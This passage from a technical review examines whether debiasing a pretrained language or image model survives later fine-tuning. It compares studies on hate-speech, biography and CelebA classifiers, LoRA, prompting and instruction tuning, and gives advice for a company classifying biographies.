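On the template sentences, upstream mitigation more than halved the disparity, though about a third of the improvement came from the extra training alone. Mitigating bias directly on the final task worked much better. On the Gab posts, upstream mitigation made almost no difference, given that results varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. For a similar dataset, Jin and colleagues consider scores on held-out posts less reliable because the test covers far fewer examples. But direct mitigation nearly halved the gap on the Gab posts, so the measure can detect a large improvement.

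The method had less effect when the two rounds used different datasets. When the first round used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the second used Gab posts, the template disparity was 12.23 with mitigation and 14.00 with two rounds of ordinary training. With the datasets swapped, it was 6.86 with mitigation and 8.26 without. Results were better for tweets in African American Vernacular English. The classifier correctly avoided flagging 81.24 per cent of presumably harmless tweets after upstream adversarial training, compared with 78.77 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.53 per cent when the adversarial training was done on the final task.

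Mitigation worked less well when the task changed more. Jin and colleagues treated a model for gender bias on the biographies, then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The model's performance on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences differed by 9.27 points. The difference was 10.54 points for a model trained on both tasks without mitigation and 8.04 for one never trained on the biographies. The mitigation therefore removed only part of the bias that training on the biographies had added.

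A company would ideally download one model treated for several biases. Jin and colleagues tried to build such models by combining datasets in the first round, with uneven results. Training on Gab posts and tweets lowered the template disparity on Stormfront from 11.04 without mitigation to 8.40. With Stormfront and tweets instead, one version had a disparity of 21.25 on Gab, compared with 12.43 without mitigation. With three datasets in the first round, one version's coreference model failed in five of six runs.

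Freezing the encoder in the second round helped protect the mitigation in only one of three tests. From Stormfront to Gab, freezing lowered the template disparity from 12.23 to 7.82, but also reduced classification quality somewhat. From Gab to Stormfront, it raised the gap on held-out posts from 18.03 to 25.02 and cut accuracy on news sentences from 81.18 to 64.60 per cent. On the tweets, accuracy fell from 81.24 to 64.80 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to adapt, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues. Penalising changes to the encoder's weights generally did not help either.

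They also investigated why the mitigation sometimes lasts. When explanation regularisation reaches a minimum of its combined loss, the gradients of the task loss and the penalty (the directions in which each would push the weights) cancel out:

∇*L*(task) = −∇*L*(penalty)

If both gradients are large, the task loss is still pushing the model to rely on identity terms, and only the penalty prevents it. The reliance can then return when a second team fine-tunes the model without the penalty. If both are close to zero, the model can do the task without relying on those terms, and further training on a similar task is unlikely to restore the reliance. In the hate-speech models, mitigation reduced both the influence of identity terms and the gradient of that influence, and both stayed low throughout the second round. The argument is weaker for a very different second task, whose loss may push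 the weights in other directions.

### Why the results differ

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jin and colleagues also ran their same-dataset test on the biographies, where the average true-positive-rate gap was 13.83 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning twice without mitigation lowered the gap to 12.59, and adding mitigation in the first round lowered it to 11.99. Mitigation therefore accounted for 0.6 points, about as much as the gap varied between runs. Mitigation on the final task lowered the gap to 9.61. Both studies suggest that a debiased starting model will do little to reduce bias for a company that classifies biographies.

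Most of the remaining disagreement concerns toxicity and hate speech, and the choice of measure explains part of it. In the Gab experiment, the same trained models showed a large improvement on template sentences and almost none on real posts, so the difference came from the measure. Template sentences are short and artificial, so an identity term makes up much of the text. A real post contains other words that the classifier may associate with hate, and reducing its reliance on the identity term doesn't remove those associations.

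Similarity between the two tasks probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. Compared with two rounds of ordinary training, mitigation reduced the template disparity on Gab by 43 per cent when the first round also used Gab, and by 13 per cent when it used Stormfront. On Stormfront, the reductions were 35 per cent when the first round also used Stormfront and 17 per cent when it used Gab. The method and type of bias were the same in these comparisons, but the amount of training data was not, and the smaller differences were within the variation between runs.

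The two studies' results may differ because they used different debiasing methods, but this is mostly conjecture. SentDebias changed only the word embeddings, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder to do a task without relying on group cues. The effect of that training might last longer because it changes how the model solves the task, but neither study tested the other's method.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, provide some indirect evidence. They debiased seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families in three ways: counterfactual data augmentation, extra dropout (switching off more of the network at random during training), and a method that removes gender information from every layer. All three reduced intrinsic bias. After fine-tuning, bias was lower on a sentence-similarity task but tended to be higher on the biographies and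 on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, so treating more than the word embeddings was evidently not enough to lower bias on every task. But none of the three methods trained the model on a labelled task, so such training could still explain the results of Jin and colleagues.

Kaneko and colleagues also tracked downstream bias during 5,500 steps of fine-tuning and saw it rise in both debiased and untreated models. They conclude that debiased models relearn bias from the texts and labels in the new data. The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because a classifier with a new head starts close to guessing and can develop a gap simply by learning the task. A more informative result is that some debiased models had higher bias than their untreated versions even early in fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tested only one model, but on six datasets and three types of bias.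 Kaneko and colleagues dismiss their findings as resting on that one model and, incorrectly, on two datasets about gender.

The type of bias may also matter. A few identity terms cause many false accusations of hate speech, and a penalty can target them more easily than the many clues to gender in a biography. To separate this explanation from the others, researchers would have to apply both debiasing methods to the same model and test each on both tasks.

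### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test is more favourable to debiasing. Arzaghi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities in answers to questions about money. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA to predict income, employment or credit risk from personal records written out as text. Across three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, the treated model was fairer than the untreated one in 23 of 27 comparisons.

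Most of the improvements were small. In Llama, the treatment reduced the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers by almost 90 per cent, to 0.06, but the disparity in equalised odds on the income task fell by only 7 per cent, from 0.300 to 0.280. Across the three models, this disparity fell by 4 to 11 per cent on the income and employment tasks. On the much smaller credit dataset, some disparities fell and others rose, with Llama's rising from 0.130 to 0.240. The paper's statistical tests measure how often fairness improved, not by how much, so a statistically significant improvement can still be small.

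Several things might explain why the treatment helped here and not in the work of Steed and colleagues. The models are larger, LoRA leaves the debiased weights in place, and both the treatment and the tasks concerned money. The records also state each person's sex, while the biographies only imply it. The study did not vary these factors one at a time. Combining the treatment with counterfactual augmentation of the task's own data gave the most consistent gains, which fits the earlier evidence that both the model and the data contribute.

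Whether fine-tuning undoes debiasing seems to depend on the model. *GRADIEND* (2025) compares applying its debiasing method before and after fine-tuning on a pronoun-resolution task. GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was debiased before fine-tuning. For most of the other models, the order mattered little, and fine-tuning alone usually lowered their bias scores. These were intrinsic scores, which measure whether the model kept its debiasing but not whether its decisions became fairer.

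Two papers from 2026 add less evidence. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased BERT and GPT-2 models on the biographies and found that their improved form of counterfactual augmentation did about as well as the ordinary form. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias in BERT models. They therefore reduce bias during fine-tuning, using distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to perform well on the worst-served group as well as on average.

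### Whether a bias score predicts decisions

The checkpoint with the best intrinsic bias score may not give the company the fairest classifier. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased, then froze them while training classifiers on top. They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as male and female terms, are to two others, such as career and family terms. WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with downstream bias across hundreds of models for coreference and hate speech in English and Spanish. The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation for coreference, but it appeared with only one of the two types of embedding.

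One possible reason is that the intrinsic and downstream tests use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with an intrinsic test built from the downstream test's words. Correlations were then moderate to high for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even when this matched intrinsic score was zero, coreference F1 could differ by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

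An intrinsic measure can also look more useful than it is when it is computed on the same dataset as the downstream measure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias under this condition, and found that the correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset. The developers of a published checkpoint cannot compute their scores on the company's biographies, so those scores may not predict downstream bias.

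On the biographies task, how strongly intrinsic bias correlates with downstream bias depends on the intrinsic test. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the task and found a strong correlation for a variant of WEAT and a weaker one for CrowS-Pairs. Five models are too few to establish which test is better. Kaneko and colleagues compared 28 models, including the debiased versions, on three intrinsic and three downstream measures. After fine-tuning, only one of the nine pairings, which involved sentence similarity, had a statistically significant correlation. On the biographies, the rank correlation with CrowS-Pairs was −0.17.

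*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that newer models can also have strong associations that don't affect their decisions. The study tested eight recent models, without fine-tuning them, on Chilean surnames. Each model guessed the social status behind a surname and, separately, scored otherwise identical applicants. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames 62 percentage points more probability of high status than common ones, yet its scores for the two groups of applicants were practically equal. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With only eight models, the plausible range runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the individual cases are more informative than the overall correlation. The link may be stronger when prompts adapt a model to a task, since *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found moderate to strong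 correlations.

These comparisons across models do not settle whether debiasing a particular model helps, because models can differ in many ways besides their bias scores, and those differences can hide a real effect or create a false one. To find out, the company would have to fine-tune both the debiased model and the original on the same biographies, several times each, and compare the gaps. This need not take much computing time. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned each model in four to six hours on a single graphics processor, with a dataset roughly a hundred times larger than the company's.

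## How data size and the choice of trained layers decide what persists

Our company has a few thousand biographies, far fewer examples than most of the text experiments used. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes the starting model less, which can preserve either a bias or a debiasing. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can add a misleading feature to a photo, remove it or control how often it appears. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simple linear model that shows why a bias can survive fine-tuning.

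### Directions that fine-tuning leaves unchanged

The model multiplies each number in the input *x* by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *w* · *x*. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability. If the correct label *y* is 1 or 0, one step of gradient descent gives

*w*(new) = *w* − η (σ(*w* · *x*) − *y*) *x*

where η sets the step size. Everything between the minus sign and the final *x* is a single number, so each step adds some multiple of the input to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning inputs. Suppose a direction *u* is at right angles to all of those inputs, so that *u* · *x* = 0 for each one. The steps then never change *u* · *w*, which is the model's sensitivity to that direction. At least one such direction exists whenever the dataset has fewer examples than the input has numbers.

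For example, a model might sort photos of faces into old (1) and young (0) using two numbers. The first is 1 for a lined face and −1 for a smooth one. The second is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A biased starting model has the weights (1, 2), so it adds 2 to the score for any photo of a man, while a debiased one has the weights (1, 0). For a photo of an old woman with the input (1, 0), both models give a score of 1 and a probability of about 0.73. With η = 1, the step adds 0.27 × (1, 0) to each model's weights. The table shows the results for this and other photos.

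| Starting weights | Fine-tuning photo | Weights after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Biased (1, 2) | Old woman (1, 0) | (1.27, 2) |
| Biased (1, 2) | Young man (−1, 1) | (1.73, 1.27) |
| Debiased (1, 0) | Old woman (1, 0) | (1.27, 0) |
| Debiased (1, 0) | Old man (1, 1) | (1.27, 0.27) |

If every fine-tuning photo shows a woman, the second weight stays at 0 in the debiased model and at 2 in the biased one. After the step in the first row, the biased model still gives a smooth-faced young man a 68 per cent probability of being old, compared with 22 per cent for a young woman. Further training on women can hide this bias. If the first weight rises to 3, the young man's probability falls to 27 per cent and the model labels him correctly, but his probability is still higher than the young woman's, which is 5 per cent.

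A photo of a young man lowers the second weight in the biased model because he contradicts the bias. A photo of an old man raises it in the debiased model, and the bias can return if most of the old people in the dataset are men. If the next photo shows a young man instead, the weight falls from 0.27 back to zero.

Salman and colleagues use the argument only to show how a bias can persist. The debiased rows apply the same formula to a case Salman and colleagues did not consider. The results suggest that debiasing lasts where the new data contain nothing about the group and is at risk where the data carry the bias.

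### Where deep networks depart from the linear model

A real classifier combines the pretrained encoder with a new head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse the simplest such network, in which both parts are linear. If a direction is at right angles to every fine-tuning input, fine-tuning doesn't change the encoder's response to it. But the head changes, so the output can still change.

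A debiased model can therefore become biased again without seeing any biased examples. Suppose the encoder produces two features and adds (1, −1) to them when a photo shows a man. A head with weights (0.5, 0.5) cancels this, and the model looks neutral. After fine-tuning on women alone, the head might have weights (0.8, 0.5), and being a man would add 0.3 to the score. If the encoder had added (0, 0) instead, no head could have brought the bias back. Removing group information from the features is safer than balancing the model's final predictions.

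Deep networks also contain nonlinear steps, and the same weights process every photo, so training on women can change the features that the network computes for men. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning changed the features of images similar to the training data more than those of dissimilar images. The linear result therefore describes only a tendency in real networks. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also shrinks the parts of the weights that the data would otherwise leave unchanged.

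### Biases that survived in image classifiers

Salman and colleagues tested the idea by planting a bias in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photos, left the labels unchanged and trained ResNet-18, a small image network. They then fine-tuned the network on other datasets with no yellow squares. To measure the surviving bias, they added the square to test photos that the model had classified correctly and counted how many it then misclassified. A model pretrained on unaltered ImageNet served as the control.

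The planted square caused extra errors on every dataset tested. The effect was smaller after full fine-tuning than after fine-tuning with frozen features. When all the layers could change, several other network designs were less affected than ResNet-18. How often the square appeared in pretraining had no clear relationship with how much bias survived, so a modest bias in the starting model won't necessarily stay modest after fine-tuning.

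Next, they added squares at random to the fine-tuning photos, so that the square no longer predicted any category. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning, but only part of it with frozen features, probably because the frozen encoder had already mixed the square with features of dogs and a new last layer could not fully separate them.

The same group also studied gender and age in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Their biased starting model learned to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photos, in which 80 per cent of the old people were men and 80 per cent of the young people were women. The control learned from photos with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. They then fine-tuned both models on 10,000 other photos, with as many old as young people within each gender. Women made up 100, 80 or 50 per cent of this dataset in its three versions. On all three,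 the model with the biased start remained more sensitive to gender than the control, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

A third experiment used biases already present in ImageNet. Models trained on it associate chain-like patterns with fences and round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten categories, none of them fences or tennis balls. When they laid a chain pattern over the test photos, the predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories. A model trained on CIFAR-10 alone showed no such shift. This suggests that what a dataset covers can matter more than its size. Fifty thousand photos would be plenty for our company, but these did not remove the bias because they included almost no examples of the pattern.

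### How much data it takes to overwrite a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces as men or women, which gave it features strongly tied to gender. They also trained three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each model on 1,024 photos to detect one of 11 other attributes, and measured the gap in false-positive rates between women and men.

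For seven attributes, the model with gendered features ended up no more biased than the most biased control. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased. Two properties of the task helped to explain the difference:

- **Correlation** is how closely the attribute is tied to gender in the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky measure it as the share of photos with the attribute that show women.
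- **Salience** is how easy gender is to learn compared with the attribute. To measure it, they trained a model on photos where the two always coincided, then tested which one it had picked up.

The starting model's bias was more likely to persist when the correlation was strong and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (salience). Eyeglasses are easy to see, so a model can detect them without relying much on gender, but a slightly open mouth is harder to detect. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise because there were only 22 observations. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.53 to 3.85 for correlation and from 0.27 to 2.34 for salience.

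Dataset size mattered too. Wang and Russakovsky repeated the fine-tuning on datasets of 16 to about 130,000 photos. For earrings, the choice of starting model stopped affecting the gap at around 512 photos. For bags under the eyes, which had a stronger correlation and were harder to learn, it took around 4,096. Models trained from scratch were less biased on small datasets, but also much less accurate.

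More data did not always help. Wang and Russakovsky selected photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which the objects were strongly tied to gender. Increasing the number of these photos from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between the gendered model and the control. They suggest that the model kept the association because it was so useful for the task. In the linear model, too, additional examples that support a bias cannot correct it.

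Changing the composition of the data worked better. In one test, only 20 per cent of the photos with bags under the eyes showed women, and the best-performing starting model's rate of wrongly detecting bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. The next table shows the results when Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share in the fine-tuning data but kept it at 20 per cent in the test data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random photo with the attribute above a random one without it.

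| Women's share of photos with the attribute | False-positive-rate gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 | 0.85 |

If 500 of the photos showed bags under the eyes, the first change would raise the number of women among them from 100 to 150. That change cut the gap by about two-fifths with no loss in AUC. With only 128 fine-tuning photos, reducing the gap took larger changes. These results show that a team can reduce downstream bias through its own data, whether the bias came from the starting model or from that data.

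Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped with objects that the starting model had rarely seen. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on 128 photos of household objects, 90 per cent from COCO, which mostly shows richer regions, and 10 per cent from the more geographically diverse Dollar Street collection. On Dollar Street test photos, a model pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent for a model pretrained on more diverse photos. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20 per cent, or about 13 more Dollar Street photos, lifted the ImageNet model to 21.7 per cent, which is still poor but a bigger improvement than the more diverse pretraining gave.

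### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement to frozen layers, since they trained every layer while Salman and colleagues often trained only the last. This explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, in which balanced data removed the bias only when every layer could change. It doesn't fit the CelebA and CIFAR-10 results, which also appeared with full fine-tuning.

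The kind of bias explains more about what persists. Yellow squares and chain patterns were missing from most of the fine-tuning datasets, so training did not penalize the model for relying on them. Gender is visible in most photos of faces, and Wang and Russakovsky's data included both men and women. A model that relied on gender would make errors on those photos, and training would correct them by reducing that reliance.

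It is unclear why some gender bias survived full fine-tuning in the age experiment on CelebA. The balanced dataset had 10,000 photos of men and women, more than twice the 4,096 at which Wang and Russakovsky's slowest example converged. One reason may be that Salman and colleagues trained their model to judge age in both rounds, so it probably classified many of the new photos correctly from the start. In the linear formula, a nearly correct prediction makes σ(*w* · *x*) − *y* close to zero, so the weights barely move. Wang and Russakovsky's gendered model had to learn a new task, which required larger changes. The two groups also used different networks and training settings, and neither tested these explanations separately.

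For our company, a debiased model trained on general text is closer to Wang and Russakovsky's case, because sorting biographies is a new task for it. A model that someone has already fine-tuned to classify occupations would be closer to the other case.

### Which layers to train

Freezing the encoder preserves whatever it has learned, so the choice of which layers to train depends on whether the company trusts the starting model or its own data more. If the debiasing is thorough and the biographies are skewed, training fewer layers is safer. If the starting model is biased and the biographies are well balanced, the image experiments favour full fine-tuning.

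Recent work on images supports freezing a well-debiased model. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that uses one facial attribute to separate a pretrained model's features into a part linked to gender and a part that is not. A new linear head then learned a related attribute from the part not linked to gender, without gender labels. Fairness improved on every measure for all three pretrained models, and average precision (a score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) stayed at 95 per cent or more of the ordinary model's. This resembles the company's plan to reuse someone else's debiasing on a new task.

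Askari and Golnari (2026) took a similar approach with chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They erased sex, race and age from a frozen encoder's features so that a linear classifier could no longer detect them, then trained new heads to diagnose disease. The erasure reduced differences between age groups in how often the model called sick patients healthy. They used both training and test patients to calculate the erasure, so the benefit might be smaller in a real deployment.

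Training more layers on a small, skewed dataset can add bias. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) fine-tuned the last 4 of 24 blocks in a model of the retina to detect glaucoma, using 420 eyes from 210 people. The healthy people were younger than those with glaucoma. In all three runs, fine-tuning nearly doubled how strongly the glaucoma score followed age among healthy eyes, but AUC did not change, so an accuracy test would have missed the added bias. Sharma also found that a small nonlinear network could still recover age from the features after a linear method had erased it. A company that freezes a debiased encoder should therefore prefer a simple linear head, or check that a larger one cannot recover the group.

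A bigger head does not affect fairness predictably either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three heads on the same frozen encoder, the largest with almost 38 million weights. The larger heads were more accurate, but differences between groups rose for some diseases and fell for others. Results were also mixed in the earlier text experiments, where freezing helped preserve the mitigation in only one of three tests.

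Freezing a starting model does not guarantee that its bias carries over in proportion. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) joined ten CLIP models, which match images to text, to a frozen language model and trained only a small connector between the two. Across 28 comparisons, bias before training never correlated to a statistically significant degree with bias after it, and the strongest correlation was 0.61. The average similarity between the models' image representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to the connector fitting every model to the same language model. However, ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and models with similar representations could all be similarly biased. The connector also learned from more than 558,000 images, so the result may not hold for a small dataset.

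In models with separate parts for images and text, it also matters which part was debiased. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that debiasing only CLIP's image encoder eliminated its measured gender gap, while in PaliGemma2, debiasing the text side was what worked. A team that wants to preserve the debiasing has to freeze the part that contains it.

The evidence on LoRA is less clear. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA can keep more of the original model's bias and toxicity than fully fine-tuned ones, especially when the inner dimension is small. If so, LoRA should also preserve more of an earlier debiasing. But *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and little effect of the inner dimension. Both could be right, because the first result is about how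 much old behaviour survives and the second is about gaps between groups on a new task.

As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues train the head alone and then fine-tune the whole network. The encoder changes less in the second stage because the head already fits the task. In their experiments, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary full fine-tuning, and accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on familiar kinds of images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones. They did not measure social bias, but the method takes little extra computation and is worth including in the company's comparison.

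### How to balance a small dataset

A dataset can be balanced overall, with equal numbers of men and women, and still be unbalanced within occupations, for example if 85 per cent of its surgeons are men. Wang and Russakovsky's datasets already had equal numbers of each gender, and the gap shrank when they changed the link between gender and the label. For our company, the equivalent would be to change the share of women within each occupation.

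Equalising the overall numbers often achieves little. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, argue that it helps only if the pretrained model represents the groups differently. They compare the features of two groups with the same label using the total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. If this distance is at most ε and a team trains only the last layer, then changing the mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most

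2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.03 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, the limit is 7 percentage points. In two chest X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect on accuracy within groups, but balancing by the angle of the X-ray, which the models represented more distinctly, raised it by 2 or 3 points. In other experiments, full fine-tuning made models up to ten times as sensitive to the mix of groups as last-layer training did. The company can measure the distance before it collects more data, though the estimate tends to be too high when a group is small.

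The best demographic mix of training data can also depend on how much data a team has. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a chest X-ray model to detect enlarged hearts. With 100 positive examples, training only on patients aged 60 or over gave an average precision 0.105 higher than training on a mix of ages. With 500, neither had a clear advantage. The researchers measured overall performance, and their margins of error do not include variation between training runs, so the result isn't a reason to train on one group. It does show that a mix chosen in a small pilot may not suit the full dataset.

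If the company can't find more female surgeons, it can give the ones it has more weight in training. To raise women's share from 20 to 30 per cent, each woman's record would have to count about 1.7 times as much as each man's. When Wang and Russakovsky reweighted the photos of bags under the eyes to this extent, the gap fell from 45 points to 34, compared with 27 when they used additional photos. Reweighting to 40 per cent brought it down to 17. However, a large weight on two or three people may lead the model to learn their peculiarities.

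Either method requires gender labels on the training data, which a debiased starting model was supposed to make unnecessary. Either may also fail on text, as happened with RoBERTa, so the company should test the method it chooses and be ready to delete gendered wording too.

### When the starting model matters most

The starting model has the most influence when there is no fine-tuning. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a model's intrinsic biases carried into its results when it used only its pretrained features to find images from a text description. With fine-tuning, the starting model has the most influence when the dataset is small, when group membership is an easy clue and the real evidence is hard to learn, and on features that the new data barely cover.

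By these criteria, a debiased model could help our company more with some occupations than with others. Three thousand biographies average about 107 per occupation, and rare occupations have far fewer. The thresholds of 512 and 4,096 photos come from yes-or-no tasks on faces, so the company can't use them to work out how many biographies it needs. It can test this by fine-tuning both the debiased and the original model on random subsets of, for example, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 biographies. If the two models' gaps converge as the subsets grow, the company's own data are overriding the starting model, and further effort should go into the biographies. If the debiased model keeps its advantage on the full set, the choice of starting model still matters.

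## Fine-tuning generative models and testing whether bias has returned

Our company could also sort its biographies with a generative model, which writes text one word or part of a word at a time. The model can read a biography and reply "surgeon", so it needs no classification head. The company could either prompt the model, which leaves its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it on labelled biographies. So far, a model's existing bias has predicted its later behaviour much better with prompting than with fine-tuning.

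### When only the prompt changes

*Bias after Prompting* used the same metric for bias before and after prompting. Its main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", in which the model has to work out who "he" is. For each occupation, the metric is

selection bias = *P*(model picks the occupation | male pronoun) − *P*(model picks the occupation | female pronoun)

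If a model picks "physician" for 70 per cent of the sentences with "he" and 40 per cent of those with "she", its selection bias for physicians is 30 points. The researchers measured intrinsic bias by letting the model continue a text, and bias after prompting by asking it a multiple-choice question, sometimes with a few solved examples. In four models of 7 to 70 billion weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations. On questions from BBQ about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but as low as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

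A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average selection bias (ignoring direction) fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points with a multiple-choice prompt. In the 8-billion-weight version, bias fell only on sentences with one grammatically possible answer, from 27.7 to 7.3 points. On ambiguous sentences, where the model had to guess or answer "unknown", the average rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7.

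There is good reason to expect these results to differ from those of the experiments on text classifiers, in which changing the pretrained model often did little to the final gaps. A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, so the associations from pretraining stay in place, and the model never trains on a dataset that could override them. Fine-tuning can strengthen, weaken or replace an association depending on how useful it is for the task.

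The measurement method also makes a high correlation more likely, because both tests used the same sentences, occupations and formula. Many fine-tuning studies instead compared different measures on different data. *Bias after Prompting* makes no causal claim, and its main comparison did not alter a model's intrinsic bias to see whether the prompted answers changed.

Asking for fairness in the prompt helped only a little. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality, and its average bias fell from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Telling it to embrace misogyny raised the figure to 32.8. In the later paper, putting neutral placeholders in the question first cut the same model's bias to 5.7 points, but in Mistral and Falcon the correlation with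 intrinsic bias remained above 0.9. Adding a statement to the prompt that most people in certain occupations were of the less expected gender lowered Llama's bias to 9.3 points but made the correlation negative (−0.47), so part of the stereotype had reversed.

### Bias after instruction tuning

Most generative models that a company can download have already gone through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Post-training changes the weights but seems to have little effect on stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* compared each model's intrinsic biases before and after instruction tuning and found correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

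In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 saved checkpoints. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. Scores then stayed broadly stable through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, with small shifts in some kinds of bias.

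They also tested which parts of the models carried the bias. In a sentence about whether people in Italy are lazy or diligent, they added noise to the model's representation of "Italy" to disrupt the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the model's internal values at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the original preference came back. When they repeated this with values swapped between the pretrained and post-trained versions, they found that mostly the same parts of the network carried the bias in both.

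Yahia and colleagues conclude that debiasing must happen during pretraining to be effective. Their evidence does not fully support this, because ordinary post-training is not designed to remove the stereotypes they measured, and targeted debiasing might remove them. The stability they found also does not settle whether a debiased model would stay debiased. If later training barely changes a model's preferences, it might leave corrected preferences unchanged too. But if debiasing only hides an association that survives elsewhere in the network, later training could bring it back.

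### Moving debiasing weights to a tuned model

BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, stores its treatment in a LoRA adapter, which makes it possible to move the treatment between versions of a model. Part of its training loss makes stereotyped text less probable. If *r* is the probability that the model now gives to such a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, this part is

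(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. The loss falls as *r* falls, but it flattens as *r* approaches zero, so training pushes less on text that is already improbable. Another part of the loss raises the probability of anti-stereotyped text, and a third keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original's. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50, the method swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples to avoid creating the opposite bias.

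The researchers trained these weights on the base versions of two models and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows StereoSet scores, where a score of 50 is neutral.

| Instruction-tuned model | Untreated | Treated directly | Given the base model's debiasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.23 | 49.18 | 53.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.04 | 48.42 | 50.75 |

The transferred weights removed most of the measured bias, and scores for language ability fell by about 1 point or less. But the training and test examples both came from StereoSet, so this was a favourable test.

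The order of the steps limits what this result can show. Let *W* be the base model's weights, *D* the change from instruction tuning and *U* the change from unlearning. The experiment produced a model with the weights *W* + *D* + *U*, but *D* was fixed before *U* was added, so training could not adjust *D* to offset *U*. A company that fine-tunes a debiased model starts from *W* + *U* and ends with *W* + *U* + *D*′, where *D*′ is learned with *U* already in place. If linking "surgeon" with "he" lowers the training loss on the company's data, training can produce a *D*′ that cancels part of *U*.

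The transfer therefore shows that one model can be both debiased and instruction-tuned. Testing whether a model fine-tuned from an unbiased base stays unbiased would require fine-tuning both the treated and the untreated base model in the same way.

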